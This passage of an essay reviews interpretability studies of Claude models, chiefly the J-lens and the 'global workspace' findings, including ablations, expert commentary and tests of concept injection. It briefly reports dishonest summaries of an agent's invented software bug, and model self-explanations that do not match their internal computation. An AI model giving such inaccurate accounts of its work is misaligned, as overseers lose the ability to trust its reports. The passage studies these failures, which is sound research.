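*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used 1,200 couplets generated by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and trained probes to predict the second rhyme word from another model's activations. On average, the rhyme came eight tokens after the line break. A probe at the line break predicted it much better than a similar probe predicted the token eight places ahead in ordinary text. The line-break probe also did better than probes within the second line, which were closer to the rhyme. The information at the line break was weaker in smaller models.

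The paper calls these representations "planning-compatible", a suitably cautious term, since the evidence comes only from probes. In ordinary text, the probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance. Prose has no line break that fixes how a sentence must end, so the results for couplets may not apply to it.

None of these studies tests whether a model prepares an argument before writing it. A model may not need to, since it can write a concession, then "but", and then use attention to fit the objection to the concession. Without preparation, however, it can't word the concession to suit the objection that follows.

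### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method of looking for prepared words in any text. At each layer and token, it lists the words that the current activations tend to make the model write, immediately or later. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

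Wang and colleagues used a simpler method on exam questions, computing logits directly from a middle layer. This assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. But later layers transform the residual stream, so the direction that leads to "fight" halfway through the model may not match the stored vector for "fight" at the end.

The J-lens corrects for this with a Jacobian, a table of rates of change. The table gives the amount by which each number in the final stream would change if a number in the current stream rose slightly. Gurnee and colleagues computed these rates for the same token and all later ones, then averaged them over 1,000 texts similar to pretraining data:

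J = average of ∂(final stream at token t′) / ∂(stream at this layer, token t), for all t′ ≥ t

lens = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here *h* is the stream being read, *norm* is the model's usual rescaling, and *W* contains the stored vectors for all tokens.

Suppose the stream has two numbers and currently holds (1, 0). The stored vector for "coming" is (1, 0) and the one for "fight" is (0, 1). The simpler method would score "coming" at 1 and "fight" at 0. But suppose that raising the first number by 1 at this layer raises the final stream's first number by 0.5 and its second by 2, on average. The J-lens then converts the stream to (0.5, 2), and "fight" wins by 2 to 0.5. (The example leaves out the rescaling.)

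In any one text, a direction might lead to "fight" only because of the surrounding words. Averaging over many texts mostly cancels out such coincidences, leaving the direction's general tendency to make the model write the word.

The lens gives every token its own direction. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has numbers, so a mixture of enough directions could reproduce almost any activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as whatever a small number of these directions, usually up to 25, can produce when added together with positive weights. The J-space part of the activations accounts for less than 10% of their variation.

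The lists of words are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they show little except the next token. In the middle layers, they often contain words that are neither in the text nor about to appear. When Sonnet 4.5 received the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight."

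The researchers then replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space and left the other activations unchanged. The model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" just before the rhyme, and the line ended in "morning light". It had changed an earlier word to suit the new ending, which is the backward planning that Qwen-3 seemed to lack. However, this is a single example, and it is again a rhyme.

### Report, control and silent reasoning

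The lens finds words that a model is disposed to write, so naturally they affect what it writes. Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether the J-space does more than this. They compared it to the global workspace, a theory from neuroscience. In that theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that all the processes can use.

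People can report such information. The researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped this for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby".

To test whether the J-space has a special role in this, the researchers computed a direction for each concept by a separate method and split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside held only 6 to 7% of the direction's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

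Claude also showed some ability to keep a topic in mind when told to, as people can. While it copied a sentence about a painting, the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits, and the lens showed "orange". When they told it to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Neither topic appeared in the copied sentence. This control was imperfect. Telling the model not to think about something left the concept in the J-space about as often as mentioning it did, while telling it that the concept was irrelevant worked better.

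One test of silent reasoning used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", and swapping this for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The model can use a single entry for several purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Such swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

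Other tasks depend on the same information without using the J-space. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue a passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the J-space in every task, but only some tasks depended on its being there.

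Similar tests covered register and tone, which are closer to tact. When asked to predict the next word of a passage, the model chose one that suited the register or tone, but the name of that register or tone rarely or never appeared in the J-space unless the researchers asked for it. So a model can match a style, at least for one word, without representing it in this reportable form.

### What remains when the J-space is blocked

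If some writing doesn't need the J-space, a model should still be able to do it with the J-space blocked. At every token, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active J-lens directions and removed the stream's component along each of them. They kept the directions for the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, so that the model wouldn't just lose the words it was about to write. They tested light, medium and heavy versions of this, which covered different ranges of layers.

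They tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks and used an intact Haiku 4.5 for comparison.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Score at or near normal, even under heavy ablation (5 tasks) | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Score well below intact Haiku 4.5 (7 tasks) | Multi-step reasoning, summarising, translating, completing analogies, answering trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |
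| Depends on how the model answers (2 versions of one test) | School mathematics, which held up much better when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly |

In multi-step reasoning, the intact model got nearly everything right, and heavy ablation reduced its score almost to zero. The mathematics result suggests that written steps can replace some of what the J-space normally holds, and the same may be true in prose. A model that first lists the reasons for and against waiting can retrieve them from the text through attention, whereas one that answers immediately has to represent them internally.

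On ordinary documents, the ablation changed the model's predictions much less than in multi-step reasoning. The predictions that did change often depended on something the text implied but didn't state, such as the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. The ablated model still continued the text fluently, but more generically.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This broadly matches the experimental results but oversimplifies them.

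The near-zero reasoning score came from a heavy ablation. The researchers took the open-ended replies from a lighter one, limited to the first third of the J-space's working layers, because removing more directions or including later layers tended to make replies incoherent. The experiments therefore don't show that a model can hold a normal conversation after an ablation heavy enough to destroy its multi-step reasoning.

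Second, the ablation also hurt performance on some tasks that people wouldn't call higher-order. The summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, yet the ablated model did badly on trivia questions. It did well on multiple-choice questions, where the right answer was already in the prompt. Most of the tasks it could still do well required it to choose, classify or copy something, while most of those it did worse on required it to produce something new from what it had read or learned.

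None of the 14 tasks measured hedging, balance or tact. A considerate reply is much more like the tasks that the ablation impaired, because the model has to write it from an overall picture of the situation. But a common medical phrase such as "usually a swollen gland" might survive, as the fluent Spanish did, while a remark about the long night seems more likely to disappear because it depends on what this woman wrote. Someone could test this guess by giving the ablated model worried messages and separately measuring its hedges, its warmth and the options it mentions.

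The closest evidence concerns descriptions of feelings. The researchers asked the model to describe what a person experiences in a particular moment, such as waiting by the phone for news they dread. After the ablation, the descriptions were still detailed and still about that person, but they read more like logs of events. The share of replies with experiential language fell sharply, while other disturbances of equal strength to the activations had little effect.

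In a separate test, the ablation only slightly reduced the quality of short stories, so the flatter descriptions weren't simply due to worse writing. A language model graded both tests, and it judged whether the descriptions conveyed experience, not whether they were kind. Still, a model that can describe frightened people only from the outside would probably have difficulty writing to them.

### Reactions before the reply

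The J-space also shows that some preparation starts while the model is still processing the user's message. Gurnee and colleagues wrote nine messages in which a user mentions a recent death in passing while asking for practical help, for example with preserving a late relative's letters. In the post-trained model, words such as "sorry", "grief" and "sympathy" were already at or near the top of the lens's list at that stage. The base model also wrote sympathetic replies, but these words were usually less prominent in its J-space until its reply began.

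The pattern was the same with messages about hazards. When a user wrote that 8,000 mg of Tylenol had taken all the pain away, the lens on the post-trained model showed "dangerous" and "WARNING" at the word "is". In the base model, it showed "pain" and "feels", which are closer to what the user might write next. So post-training seems to make the model prepare the Assistant's reaction earlier. The researchers only read the J-space in these tests, so they didn't show that the early words cause the later sympathy or warning.

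A prepared objection doesn't always reach the text. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to make choices with no agreed right answer, such as between better animal welfare and lower food costs. They then wrote the start of a new reply for Claude, committing it to the option it had rejected. Right after the commitment, "BUT" was prominent in the J-space, far more so than in the base model.

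Yet Claude went on to argue for the rejected option in 88% of cases and never switched to the one it had preferred. When the researchers instead began the reply with a factual error or a plainly wrong claim about someone else's preferences, Claude corrected itself or stopped in nearly every case.

This is the study's closest example to the concession about waiting. The activations held something like an objection, but the text was still one-sided. The model had presumably learned to continue consistently from an opening that seemed to be its own, and the "BUT" wasn't strong enough to change that. A one-sided reply is therefore weak evidence that a model had no opposing consideration available.

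Training can change which considerations are available to a model as it writes. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles to the task, not on how to finish it. In a later test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had invented a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07, although nobody asked it to reflect. When the researchers removed the J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22.

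Researchers might be able to teach a model balance in a similar way, by training it on what it would say if someone interrupted it to ask about the other side. Nobody has reported trying this.

### How far the comparison with a workspace goes

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study, including Dehaene and Naccache, the neuroscientists who developed the version of workspace theory that inspired much of it. In their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the finding a landmark but also list important differences between the J-space and the human workspace.

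In the brain, a faint image either enters the workspace or fades away, with little in between. Dehaene and Naccache thought the study hadn't shown this for the J-space. The researchers then added a test with words blended from two country names. Early layers represented the blend, while later layers settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as progress, but still say that all-or-nothing entry "remains to be fully demonstrated".

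About 25 J-lens directions are active at a time, while human working memory holds three or four items. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that many of the 25 are different aspects of one idea. Later tests with lists of unrelated words support this. Only about six of the words were present at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

They also point out that the brain sustains a thought through circulating signals, while a transformer passes each token through its layers once. The layers allow some step-by-step work, but the transformer can continue a line of thought beyond that only by writing more tokens. The J-space also has no dedicated neurons, since its directions use the same units as everything else. Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, and its sense of self differs from a person's.

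These differences matter most for whether Claude is conscious, though the study takes no position on whether it has feelings. For prose, the most relevant difference is capacity, because weighing two options requires representing both. In one test, Claude held two unrelated concepts at once with little difficulty while copying a sentence. When one of the two was a sum, the other concept and the sum's answer almost never appeared at the same token, and the answer appeared in 72% of trials instead of 95%. So Claude can probably hold a point and its qualification at once, but working something out about one may briefly displace the other.

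The lens produces only a list of words, which is a more serious limitation for studying arguments. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show how the concepts relate. "Wait", "doctor" and "but" would look the same for "wait, but see a doctor if it grows" as for "see a doctor, but it can wait", although these put the emphasis in opposite places. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write. The researchers can't make sense of some of its lists, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space.

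Neel Nanda's contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an independent replication, on an open model, of some of Anthropic's basic findings.

### Can a model notice an implanted thought?

When a model writes "I'm not certain" or "I considered both options", the reader may take this as a report on what happened inside the model. Researchers can test such reports by putting a known concept into the model's activations and asking it to identify the concept.

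Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it detected. While Claude processed this message, they added the J-lens direction for a concept such as "lightning". Claude named the right concept in most trials and didn't write the word earlier in its reply, so the added direction hadn't simply made it repeat the word. When the researchers instead added the part of a concept's direction outside the J-space, Claude seldom named the concept, even at several times the strength.

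Some attention heads specialise in carrying J-space content from one token to another. Switching off the top 1% of these reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not lower it. The reports therefore depend on specific heads carrying information from the earlier activations to the answer.

However, the test is easier than it sounds, because the researchers began Claude's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, so it only had to say which one. With nothing implanted, the most likely answer was "elephant", a word that was already in the J-space when the model processed the question. The test shows that the model can name a concept in its J-space, but not that it can tell an implanted concept from one of its own or notice that nothing was implanted.

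A model's reports about how it reached an answer are less trustworthy than its reports about what it represents. Dehaene and Naccache recall earlier work by the same group in which a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it did. The J-space may explain why. When Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the result 21 appeared in the J-space, but swapping the 4 or the 17 there had almost no effect on the answer, so the addition seems to have happened elsewhere. Similarly, a model that writes "I considered both options" might name the options correctly and still be wrong about why it favoured one.
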